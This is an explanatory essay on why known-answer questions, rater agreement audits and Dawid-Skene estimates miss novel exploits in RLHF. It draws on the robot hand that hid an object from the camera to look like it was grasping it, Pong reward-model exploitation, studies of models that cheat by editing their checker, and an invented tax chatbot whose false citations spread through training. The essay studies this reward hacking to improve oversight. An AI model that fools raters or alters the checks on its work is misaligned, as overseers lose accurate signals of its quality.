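# Why known-answer questions and rater calibration miss new exploits

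## How human raters are checked and how a trained model can get past them

A rater is a person who labels data or judges the outputs of an AI system, though a second AI system sometimes fills the role. Companies that buy this work check raters by mixing in questions with known answers, measuring how often raters agree, and keeping a running score for each rater. These methods were developed for jobs such as tagging photographs, where the raters' answers don't change the photographs. Ratings are now also used to train AI systems, and this does change the material being rated, because a system's outputs drift toward whatever raters have approved, including faults they failed to notice.

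In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots on human judgments. One robot was supposed to grasp an object while people watched through a camera and judged its attempts. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The two positions look much alike on a flat screen. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate depth. This early case is still one of the simplest examples of a novel exploit, meaning a kind of faulty output that wins approval and that nobody included in the checks when writing them.

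### From ratings to behaviour

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version behind the robot experiments. It runs in a loop:

1. The policy, which is the model under training seen as something that chooses outputs, produces some behaviour. For the robots this meant video clips of one to two seconds. For a chatbot it means several answers to the same prompt.
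2. A rater looks at two of these outputs and picks the better one, or calls a tie, or gives up on the comparison.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and gives every output a numerical score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model.
5. The adjusted policy produces new outputs, some of which go back to the raters.

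Chatbot developers often collect several verdicts on one output, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes a step in which developers combine them, for instance by majority rule.

The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with a short formula. If two clips have total predicted rewards R₁ and R₂, then

P(rater prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater has a 10% chance of choosing at random, so the predicted probability never rises above 95% however far apart the scores are. This assumption suits a rater who occasionally hits the wrong key, but it poorly describes the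 people watching the robot hand, whose mistakes all ran in the same direction. Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns to give high scores to what raters consistently prefer by mistake.

A consistent rating error also affects the scores of behavior the raters never saw. Raters in these experiments saw less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model trained on their judgments scored the rest. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, an evaluator made about 900 comparisons in under an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

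### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known correct answer, mixed into the ordinary work to test the rater. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes gold questions as a common approach, and a practical one because a computer can mark the answers. For the grasping task, a gold question might pair a clip of a real grasp with a clip in which the hand closes well to one side of the object. A rater who prefers the second clip is probably not paying attention.

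Gold questions also help calibrate raters, which means training and testing them on examples until their judgments match a reference. Raters may get little preparation. Christiano and colleagues, for example, asked their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it, and gave them a line or two on what counts as good play.

In RLHF, the developers often supply the correct answers to known-answer questions. Coyne argues that testing raters against developers' labels makes sense when the raters' job is to extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for. If so, the test can't catch mistakes that the developers make too. If they had watched the robot hand through the same camera and believed it had grasped the object, they could have recorded the wrong answer as the correct one.

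### Agreement audits

An agreement audit measures how often raters agree with each other or with an expert. Comparing ordinary raters with each other requires no answer key. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 outputs. Both accept 85, both reject 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater accepting five that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 90%.

That figure flatters them, because most outputs are acceptable and two people who accept nearly everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

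κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Each rater here accepted 90 outputs and rejected 10, so C = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter call this problem "two wrongs make a right", because raters who make the same mistake still agree. If two raters are each 80% accurate on a two-way choice and err independently, they will agree on the wrong answer 4% of the time, which is perhaps tolerable. But errors are often not independent. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project to mark names in text in which several raters missed the same hard names,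 and these shared mistakes raised their agreement.

An output that looks right but is wrong is like one of those hard names. If we add 10 such outputs to the example above and both raters accept them all, raw agreement rises from 90% to 91% and kappa from 0.44 to 0.45, even though both raters missed all ten faults.

### Rater scores

A rater score is a running estimate of one rater's accuracy. The simplest version is the share of gold questions answered correctly, so a rater who gets 18 of 20 right scores 90%. Companies use the scores to keep or remove raters, or to weight their answers. Ipeirotis (2011) argued that a simple cut-off gives good workers no reason to do more than meet it, and costs decent, useful workers their jobs. He proposed paying workers according to their estimated quality instead.

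Gold questions cost money to write, and many projects have few or none. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had faced the same shortage with patient records, where doctors' entries conflict and nobody has the true answer. Their method estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company that offers the method as software, documents it as two alternating steps:

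- Take the current estimates of each rater's error rates, and work out how probable each possible answer is for each item.
- Take those probabilities, and re-estimate each rater's error rates.

The calculation starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and repeats until the numbers stop changing much. Passonneau and Carpenter illustrate the first step with invented figures, which are easy to apply to outputs that are either faulty or acceptable. Suppose 20% of outputs are faulty and three raters have the following records.

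| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a faulty output faulty | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Calls an acceptable output faulty | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Verdict on this output | faulty | faulty | acceptable |

The weight for "faulty" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The weight for "acceptable" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Scaled to add up to one, these are 11% and 89%. The best rater's answer prevails over the other two, partly because most outputs are acceptable. The method also gives no weight to a rater whose answers are unrelated to the truth, such as one who accepts nine outputs in ten regardless of their content.

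This method improves on counting votes, but it multiplies the raters' error rates together, which assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. For a faulty output that all three raters accept, the same calculation puts the probability of a fault at 0.6%. The second step then counts all three raters as having answered correctly. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge a related limit, which is that the model can't separate truth from lies when too many raters answer wrongly on purpose. Honest raters who share a blind spot produce much the same data.

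A recent variant, *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), has a similar limit. It aims to use preferences clicked by ordinary chatbot users, for whom gold questions and repeated questions are impractical. The two answers come from different models, and each user has an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If a share p of the whole population would prefer the first model's answer, the user picks it with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). A user with η = 0 picks at random, while one with η = 1 counts as a perfect rater because their choices follow the population's preferences. An answer that would mislead most people therefore raises p, and an attentive user who is also misled is not rated as less attentive.

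### What the checks were built to catch

The checks are sensibly designed for problems that buyers of ratings have every day. Ipeirotis uses "spammer" to mean a worker who assigns labels at random, and both gold questions and error-rate estimates expose such workers quickly. Daniel and colleagues list more inventive cheats, who generate answers by machine, copy them from elsewhere, or collude. The checks also target incompetence, and their survey reports evidence that qualification tests screen out unprepared workers and raise output quality.

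Known-answer questions also catch honest raters who have misread the instructions. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge a hopping robot first by how far its centre moved to the right, and to consider height only to break a near-tie. A contractor who reversed the two rules would get many comparisons wrong despite working hard. A few such questions, each pairing a robot that hops right with one that leaps on the spot, would reveal the mistake within minutes.

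In all these failures, a better rater would have given a different answer, and the buyer knows the right answer or can get it by asking more people. Neither is true of the robot hand. The same contractors were instructed to decide only on events they actually witnessed in the clip, and a rater who faithfully applied that rule to the hand would conclude that they had seen a grasp.

### Gamed checks, fooled reward models and fooled raters

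People sometimes use "gaming the feedback" to describe any training run in which ratings diverge from quality, so the phrase covers at least three different failures that need different fixes.

Sometimes raters game the check. A rater who learns to recognise gold questions can answer those carefully and click through the rest, and two raters who share answers will have high agreement. The raters cause these problems, and the usual fixes are to write new gold questions or to look for raters whose answers depend on each other more than they should.

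In other cases the policy exploits errors in the reward model that a rater would catch. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the beginning of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Human error played no part, because the comparisons came from a program with access to the game's true score. The reward model had learned only from early play and gave high scores to later play that didn't deserve them. A rater who saw one of these volleys beside a winning shot could correct the error, so the fix is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. The experiment led Christiano and colleagues to recommend this in general.

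In the robot hand example, the policy fools the rater, and collecting more comparisons makes the problem worse. Raters again mistake a hidden object for a held one in each new clip, which strengthens the reward model's error. The reward model then scores very well on the usual measure, which is how accurately it predicts its raters' judgments. The rest of the discussion is mainly about this failure. "Fools" doesn't imply that the policy plans to deceive, since reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whatever the reason for the score.

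A rough way to tell the last two apart is to show the faulty output to a careful rater. If she rejects it, the reward model is at fault, but if she approves it after an honest effort, the output has fooled her. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because raters can put in more or less effort. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to answer the average query, and a rater who misses a fault at that speed might catch it if she spends a full minute.

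### Novel to the check

Here, an exploit is "novel" to a particular set of checks if nobody put a case of that kind into the gold set or the examples on which the raters trained. A publicly known exploit can still be novel in this sense. The robot hand trick has been public since 2017, but it would be novel to a grasping project whose gold clips contain only obvious misses.

It is hard to say how similar a new fault must be to the practice cases for raters to catch it. Raters who have practised on a hand that hides the object from the front may or may not notice a different arm hiding it from another angle. Kinds of fault have no sharp boundaries, so a gold set that covers one may also help raters catch a similar one.

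Once someone discovers an exploit and writes a gold question about it, the check can measure how many raters miss it, though a rater with a perfect score on a short test could still miss a fair number of cases. Measuring the miss rate doesn't lower it. If the camera's picture is truly ambiguous, good raters will fail the new question along with bad ones, and removing everyone who fails would leave few raters. OpenAI added white lines to the picture instead of changing how it chose raters. An audit that compares raters with an expert can catch an exploit that no gold question anticipates, but the expert needs something the raters lack, such as a second camera, because an expert with the same view would probably agree with them.

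## What a good score on known-answer questions proves

Suppose a company is training a chatbot to answer tax questions, and it pays people to approve or reject the answers. The company tests one rater with 50 gold questions, each showing a faulty answer. Some answers give a wrong figure, some use last year's rates, and some ignore the question. She rejects all 50. Her perfect score proves something about her, and a short calculation shows how much.

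### The rule of three

If m is her false approval rate, the share of faulty answers she accepts as good, her probability of catching all 50 faults is (1 − m)⁵⁰. At m = 10%, that probability is only 0.5%, so a rate that high is implausible. The probability reaches 5% when m is 5.8%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that her false approval rate is below about 6%. After a perfect score, dividing 3 by the number of items gives roughly the same limit, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A single mistake would have raised the limit to about 9%.

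This rule of three is used mostly in medicine, for trials in which nobody reports a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in medical literature to 1975. The rule uses only the number of patients, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. A trial with thousands of patients can report no hearing loss if nobody tested their hearing. For a rater, the equivalent question is which faults the company put in the gold set.

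The rule also applies to subgroups. Suppose the 50 gold faults consist of 20 wrong figures, 20 outdated rates and 10 answers that ignore the question. If the rater catches them all, the limit is 14% for each of the first two kinds and 26% for the third. There is no limit for a kind of fault with no gold questions, so the rater might accept every case.

The chatbot sometimes gives a wrong answer and cites a real section of the tax code that doesn't support it. Raters like to see a citation and rarely look it up. Nobody at the company has noticed this fault, so the gold set contains no false citations.

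### The mix of faults

Over all faulty answers, the rater's false approval rate is a weighted average:

m = (1 − q) · m_known + q · m_new,

where q is the share of faulty answers that belong to the new kind. The gold questions measure m_known and carry no information about m_new. While false citations are 1% of all faults this hardly matters, because even a rater who accepts every one of them has an m of at most 6.9%. If false citations grow to half of all faults, the same rater with the same gold score could be accepting 53% of faulty answers.

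Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases "covariate shift" if the right answer to each case stays the same. The standard correction reweights the test to match the new mix. If a kind of fault made up 10% of the gold set and now makes up 30% of the chatbot's faults, each gold question of that kind gets three times the weight. The correction can't help with false citations because no gold questions cover them.

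In RLHF, the raters' own approvals cause covariate shift, whereas textbook examples usually have an outside cause, such as a hospital's patients getting older.

### Two rounds of training

Suppose that raters approve 95% of correct answers, 5% of answers with known faults and 90% of answers with false citations. The 5% is close to the highest rate consistent with the perfect score on the gold questions. Such a rater would average 95% on those questions and get all 50 right only about one time in 13, so the perfect score would have involved some luck.

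At the start, 70% of the chatbot's answers are correct, 29.7% have known faults and 0.3% have false citations. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Brun and Sun (2026) analyse a general form of this rule in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. The rule corresponds to the common practice of sampling many outputs, keeping the successful ones and training the model on those.

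| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Known faults | 29.7% | 2.2% | 0.12% |
| False citations | 0.3% | 0.40% | 0.38% |
| False citations as a share of faults (q) | 1% | 15% | 77% |
| False approval rate over all faults (m) | 6% | 18% | 70% |
| Average gold score | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Raters approve a false citation 90% of the time and a known fault 5% of the time, so the odds of a false citation against a known fault rise 18-fold each round, from 1:99 to 18:99 to 324:99. The raters haven't changed, and the gold questions still contain only the old faults, so the raters would score the same on them after round 2 as at the start.

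By most measures this training run is a success. Faulty answers fall from 30% to 0.5% of all answers, and faulty answers that raters approve fall from 1.8% to 0.35%. But the gold score no longer shows how well raters catch the faults that remain. A score of 95% roughly matches the share of faults they catch at the start, but two rounds later they catch only three in ten.

False citations become a large share of faults sooner when raters do better on the gold test. If raters approved only 1% of known faults, the odds that a fault is a false citation would rise 90-fold each round, and false citations would make up 48% of all faults after the first round. The company would have fewer faults in total, as it wants, but the gold score would be out of date after one round.

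Raters in RLHF usually compare answers rather than approve them one at a time, which limits how quickly any one output can spread. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which people pick the best of K samples and the model retrains on the picks. An output's share can grow by at most a factor of K per round, so it can at most double when people compare pairs.

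They also show that, when K is very large, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. Many developers use such a penalty, which acts like a cap on the number of rounds. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate, a penalty of strength 1/2 gives the last column of the table.

Ferbach and colleagues also analyse the safeguard of mixing data from the original model into every round. If half of the tax chatbot's training data came from its original version, false citations would settle at about 2% of faults and the false approval rate at 7%. The gold score would then stay roughly accurate, but about 16% of answers would still be faulty, a serious drawback for the company.

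### When the exploit takes over

In the table, false citations never exceed 0.4% of answers. Correct answers are approved slightly more often than false citations, and Brun and Sun prove that under this rule the outputs with the highest success rate eventually displace the rest, provided that the starting model produces them at all. This can take many rounds when other outputs have nearly the same success rate. If correct answers are approved 95% of the time and false citations 90%, the ratio of false citations to correct answers takes about 13 rounds to halve.

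A novel exploit spreads through all the outputs in two situations, and the first is when correct answers are rare. Suppose the chatbot faces much harder questions and gets only one answer in a thousand right, while three in a thousand have false citations and the rest have known faults. With the same approval rates, 71% of all answers have false citations after four rounds. The correct answers eventually catch up, but by then the company has probably shipped the chatbot or given up on it.

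In the other situation, raters approve the exploit more often than they approve correct answers. This is quite plausible for tax questions, where the correct answer is often "it depends". If raters approved only 80% of correct answers, false citations would overtake correct answers after about 46 rounds, even if they started at 0.3%.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran something close to a real test of this calculation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using other models as raters. They listed 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct, and measured how often each rater accepted each kind. They multiplied this false approval rate by how often the model produced that kind of answer before training. Of 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the kind with the highest product was the first to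 spread. The kind with the highest false approval rate was the first to spread in only six of them.

The raters' overall accuracy was almost useless as a warning of exploits. The six raters measured on the model's own answers had balanced accuracies of 93% to 99%. When Lyu and colleagues used accuracy to rank which kinds of exploit would spread, it did worse than guessing. Of two closely related raters, the model exploited the more accurate one (97.9%) in all three runs on hard problems, and the other (93.3%) in only one of three.

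Difficulty mattered in the way the invented example suggests. The starting model solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones, and exploitation occurred only on the hard ones. The training method samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average, so a worthless answer gains only if the rater accepts it more often than the rest of its group, which is easy when nearly all the others are wrong. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

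Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless answers in the model's fine-tuning data. Without this, the model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, about 0.01%, and three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The 0.3% in the invented example is therefore a high estimate of how often the exploit would appear. But all 14 kinds of worthless answer were already public, and nobody can compute the product for a fault that isn't on the list.

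A few examples of cheating can be enough to teach a model an exploit when the test always accepts it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks the solution, and let them edit both. They first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. All of these had passed the check, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating.

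After further training against the same check, one model's rate of cheating in its final answers rose from near zero to over 96%. But another model of similar size stayed near zero even after seeing the cheating examples, and six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any such examples never learned to cheat.

### Random audits

The company could also have an expert read a random sample of answers, without deciding in advance what to look for. If a share s of answers have false citations, a sample of n contains at least one such answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. After the first round s is about 0.4%, so a sample of 100 has a 33% chance of containing one. The expert would have to read about 760 answers for a 95% chance.

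To find a false citation, an expert must both sample it and recognise that it is false. An expert who looks up every citation will recognise the false ones. One who reads as the raters do, and catches one in ten, has about a 4% chance of finding a false citation in 100 answers, and would need some 7,600 answers for a 95% chance. Time is therefore much better spent looking up citations than reading a larger sample quickly.

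Audits have a better chance of catching an exploit once it has spread. In the version with very hard questions, 71% of answers end up with false citations, so a random sample of five answers would almost certainly include one, and the auditor's only difficulty would be noticing the false citation.

### More raters with the same blind spot

Companies often deal with individual error by asking several people and taking the majority answer. The classic argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters err independently, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be right when each voter is usually right, and more likely to be wrong when each is usually wrong.

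A panel of raters can score better on known-answer questions than any of its members and also be easier to exploit. If three of the tax raters vote on every answer, each with the approval rates given above, their majority accepts only 0.7% of known faults, down from 5%, but 97% of false citations, up from 90%. The odds of a false citation relative to a known fault then rise about 134-fold in a round instead of 18-fold, and false citations make up 58% of faults after the first round.

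Measuring how often raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem. Any two of these raters agree on about 90% of answers both at the start and after two rounds. Cohen's kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.02, but it would fall to the same value without any false citations, because by then almost every answer is correct and most of the remaining disagreements come from raters rejecting good answers at random. A manager who investigated the drop would find nothing wrong with the raters and might correctly conclude that the chatbot had improved.

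*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) justifies the assumption that raters err independently by saying that crowd workers generally don't know each other and live in different places, so they don't influence one another. All of that could be true of the tax raters, and they would still make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent within each kind of fault, the correlation between their errors is zero on the gold questions but 0.64 on the chatbot's actual faults after one round, simply because some faults are hard for everyone and others are easy for everyone.

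According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, medical tests err together when they measure the same substance in the blood, or when they all work better on severe cases than on mild ones. False citations are like mild cases in that they are harder for every rater to catch, so raters tend to miss them together.

Panels of AI raters show the same effect on a large scale. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. He then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

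n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine raters are worth 2.2. When all nine agreed they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent raters of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But even on the items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Using a rougher method, he estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people seem to share fewer errors than these models do, but still many.

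Better raters may share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies that were each 91% to 93% accurate. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. Hossain and colleagues also found that when only some members of a panel share a blind spot, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a panel is safe.

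### Why Dawid and Skene's method accepts the shared mistake

Dawid and Skene's method relies on two assumptions that false citations break. The key one, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), is that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the other, that a rater's verdict depends on an item only through its true label. The method therefore gives each rater a single false approval rate for all faulty answers, so it can't represent a rater who approves 5% of some kinds and 90% of others.

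Suppose three tax raters all approve an answer at the start of training. Using the rates from the gold questions, the method gives "faulty" a weight of 0.3 × 0.05³, or 0.0000375, and "correct" a weight of 0.7 × 0.95³, or 0.60. The estimated probability of a fault is therefore about 1 in 16,000. The true probability is about 1 in 270 once false citations are included.

The method then re-estimates the raters' error rates from its own answers, which lowers the estimated accuracy of anyone who does see the problem. If a fourth rater looks up the citation and rejects the answer, the method still puts the probability of a fault at only 0.1%, so it counts her rejection as an error. This barely affects her score while false citations are rare. In the version where 71% of answers contain one, she would seem to reject about seven good answers in ten, and the company might well dismiss the only rater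 who was doing the job properly.

Kohli tried the method on his nine models. It was right 70.7% of the time on one set of sentences, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote, and 89.5% of the time on another, compared with 88.7%. Weighting the models by their known accuracy hardly helped either. If nearly all the models make the same mistake, a cleverer way of counting their votes can do little to correct it.

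The method is still useful. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it a simplification of reality but also the workhorse of crowdsourcing, and it suits the careless or confused raters that companies mostly deal with. A simulation of medical tests in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the accuracy estimates, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but according to *Latent Class Analysis*, it is typically very hard to tell from the data which form of dependence is present when there are ten or fewer tests. Companies would usually face the same difficulty, because few pay more than ten raters to judge the same answer.

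### When a good score carries over

Practice on known faults can help raters catch new ones, contrary to what the argument so far assumes, because gold questions can teach a general habit of checking. If the company's feedback on outdated rates teaches raters to open the tax code and check, they will also catch many false citations, even though no gold question contains one. A gold question with an invented section number might also make raters suspicious of real section numbers.

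How much carry-over is enough depends on the goal. To keep the gold score accurate, raters would have to catch false citations as often as they catch known faults, because any gap makes q grow. To stop false citations from spreading, raters would only have to approve them less often than the average answer. Raters initially approve 68% of answers to the ordinary tax questions, so even if they approved 60% of false citations, the share of false citations would shrink. On the very hard questions they approve only about 5% of answers, so they would have to catch nearly every false citation.

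Some raters do resist a broad range of exploits. One rater that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted each of the 14 kinds of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run against it ended in exploitation. They also found that one kind of answer failed to spread even though another rater accepted it 30% of the time, because that rater was already accepting 26% of the model's answers.

Once somebody has found an exploit, a few gold questions are enough to test for it. A rater who accepts 90% of false citations has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching five in a row, so five new gold questions would show whether the tax raters have this weakness.

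The company regains the full statistical guarantee if it draws its gold questions from the current chatbot's answers and labels them correctly. The gold faults are then a random sample of the faults raters actually face, so the rule of three covers all of them, including kinds nobody has named. A sample of 50 faults from the original chatbot would contain no false citations 61% of the time, but a fresh sample taken after the first round would almost certainly contain several. A rater with the approval rates above would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of a perfect score on the fresh sample.

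Each guarantee applies only to the version of the chatbot that produced the sample. A score from the original chatbot's faults supports a limit of about 6%, which is right for that version but wrong by a factor of more than ten after two rounds of training. The company would have to draw new questions as training goes on, and this takes more labelling as the chatbot improves. Finding 50 faults takes about 1,900 correctly labelled answers after the first round and about 10,000 after the second.

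Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the errors that a panel's members share. They used 100 labelled examples for each new dataset. That is enough to detect a common error, but if an error affects only 0.4% of answers, 100 examples have a 33% chance of including at least one case.

Correct labels are the harder condition to meet. If the person who labels the new gold questions doesn't look up citations either, a rater who rejects false ones loses points and learns from the feedback to accept them.

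## CrowdFlower's automatically generated test questions

CrowdFlower was a company that split large data jobs into small tasks and paid raters to do them on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, 2011) describes how the company checked raters with gold questions, which have known answers, written by a program. The system raised accuracy substantially. But in one job matching business records, raters made a mistake that none of the questions covered, and the company found it only by auditing their answers.

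### Making a gold question from a correct record

CrowdFlower used gold questions both to train raters and to remove those who did badly:

1. A new rater answers four gold questions as training, with feedback on her mistakes.
2. She moves on to the ordinary tasks, which have more gold questions mixed in.
3. From the fourth gold question onward, the system keeps a running score of her accuracy on them.
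4. If the score falls below a threshold, the system removes her from the job.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) gives the platform's later default threshold as 70%, over at least four gold questions. A rater must therefore get at least three of the first four right. Someone who guesses yes or no at random passes 31% of the time, while a good rater who is right 90% of the time fails 5% of the time. But the score keeps updating as raters answer more gold questions, so the guesser has at most a 6% chance of still being on the job after 20.

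To generate the questions, CrowdFlower's staff first spot-checked answers and noted the raters' common mistakes. The company then took records it knew to be correct and altered them so that a rater making one of those mistakes would approve them. If raters were approving businesses in the wrong place, for example, a program could change the city and state, and if they weren't reading the name, it could change the name. When a rater approved an altered record, the feedback could point to the detail she had missed.

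One correct record can yield many questions, since the program can substitute many different wrong cities. The company knows the answers because its own program introduced the errors. A few questions will be flawed, for instance when a restaurant chain also has a branch in the substituted city, but a person can remove these much faster than she could write the whole set.

Test questions that are inexpensive to create matter to a company that runs many jobs. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) also proposed a way to create gold questions automatically, but tested it only in a simplified model, while CrowdFlower used its system on real jobs.

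### How much accuracy improved

Oleson and colleagues report two experiments in which gold questions raised accuracy, from 88% to 99% in the first and from 83% to 92% in the second. Gold questions eliminated about eleven in twelve errors in the first experiment and about half in the second, which is a large improvement for a check that needs little manual work.

These gains came partly from raters learning from the feedback and partly from the worst raters losing the job. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* gives some idea of what feedback can do when nobody is removed. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked raters on Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. They scored the answers by how closely each box overlapped the correct one, and counted a missed face as zero.

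The average score was 73.7 out of 100 without gold questions. It rose to 75.5 when raters occasionally saw the correct boxes after submitting an answer, along with a warning that they could lose future tasks for poor work. Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried four other methods, including paying by the number of faces and dividing each photograph among several raters, but none raised the score.

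A later version added bonuses for good work, removal for repeated failures and a running score at the top of the screen, and reached 79.3. Because these changes were made together, it's unclear how much removal alone contributed. The raters had already qualified for this kind of task, so there were probably fewer careless people to remove than in an open CrowdFlower job.

### The mistake that nobody had listed

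CrowdFlower's method assumes that raters' errors fall into distinct kinds and that spot checks are enough to list them. This is often reasonable, because raters on the same job read the same instructions, look at the same fields and take the same shortcuts. A rater who never checks the address will make the same mistake hundreds of times, and somebody who reads a page or two of her answers will probably notice.

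The company's own results show where the assumption can fail. As it scaled up a job over four rounds, accuracy was 95%, 89%, 94% and 92.5%. An audit of the second round found that raters were accepting businesses whose names merely resembled the right one. CrowdFlower had no gold questions for this error, so raters could keep making it without lowering their scores. The company then wrote some, and accuracy recovered in the third round.

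A test question about names wouldn't necessarily have caught the problem. If a program replaces "Riverside Dental" with "Hilltop Motors", a rater who only glances at the name will still reject the record, but she may then accept "Riverside Dental Supply", which sells equipment to dentists. Only a question with a similar name tests whether raters check the name closely enough. A list of mistakes can look complete because its categories are broad, even when the questions in each category are easy.

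The error was easy to find once somebody looked. If it accounted for the whole six-point drop, a random sample of 50 answers would have contained an example about 95% of the time. An auditor who carefully compared the two records could see that they described different businesses, even without knowing to look for similar names.

The last two rounds are harder to interpret. If an audit covers 200 answers, an accuracy of 94% has a margin of error of more than three points, so the later drop to 92.5% could easily be chance. It could also come from another mistake that nobody had listed yet.

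### Spreading questions across the known mistakes

A company must then decide how many gold questions to write for each mistake on its list. Oleson and colleagues spread them evenly across the kinds of error, based on an earlier CrowdFlower experiment on the mix of correct answers. In that experiment, *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), 255 raters judged whether products matched a shopper's search. An iPhone case, for example, doesn't match a search for "iphone", although it is related. Of the results they judged, 82.67% were "Not Matching".

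Le and colleagues divided the raters at random into five groups. All had to pass a training stage and then saw five gold questions for every 20 ordinary ones, but the share of gold questions with the answer "Not Matching" ranged from 8% to 84%. Three ways of answering compare as follows:

| | Accuracy of one rater, on average | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "Not Matching" | 82.67% | 82.67% |
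| Gold questions with the most even mix of answers | 74.9% | 87.67% |
| Gold questions that mirror the real mix | 79.0% | 85% |

Individual raters did best when the gold questions had the real mix of answers, but their majority vote did best when the mix was even. Le and colleagues explain that raters quickly notice when one answer dominates and start to favour it. Each rater is then right more often, because that answer really is common, but they also miss the same exceptions, which a majority vote can't correct.

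Mirrored gold questions also let lazy raters through. Someone who always answers "Not Matching" would get 84% of the mirrored questions right, above a 70% threshold, but only 47% of those in the even mix. However, the two majority votes differed by less than three points, and Le and colleagues ran each mix only once. They note that raters may have remembered earlier versions of the task in which most results matched.

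The same reasoning applies to kinds of error. Suppose nine in ten known mistakes in a business directory involve the wrong city and one in ten involves the wrong name. If 20 gold questions follow these proportions, only two test the name, and a rater who never reads it scores 90%. If the questions are split evenly, ten test each mistake, so she scores 50% and loses the job. Her score no longer estimates how many errors she would catch in the real directory, but the company can use it to detect the habit it wants to correct.

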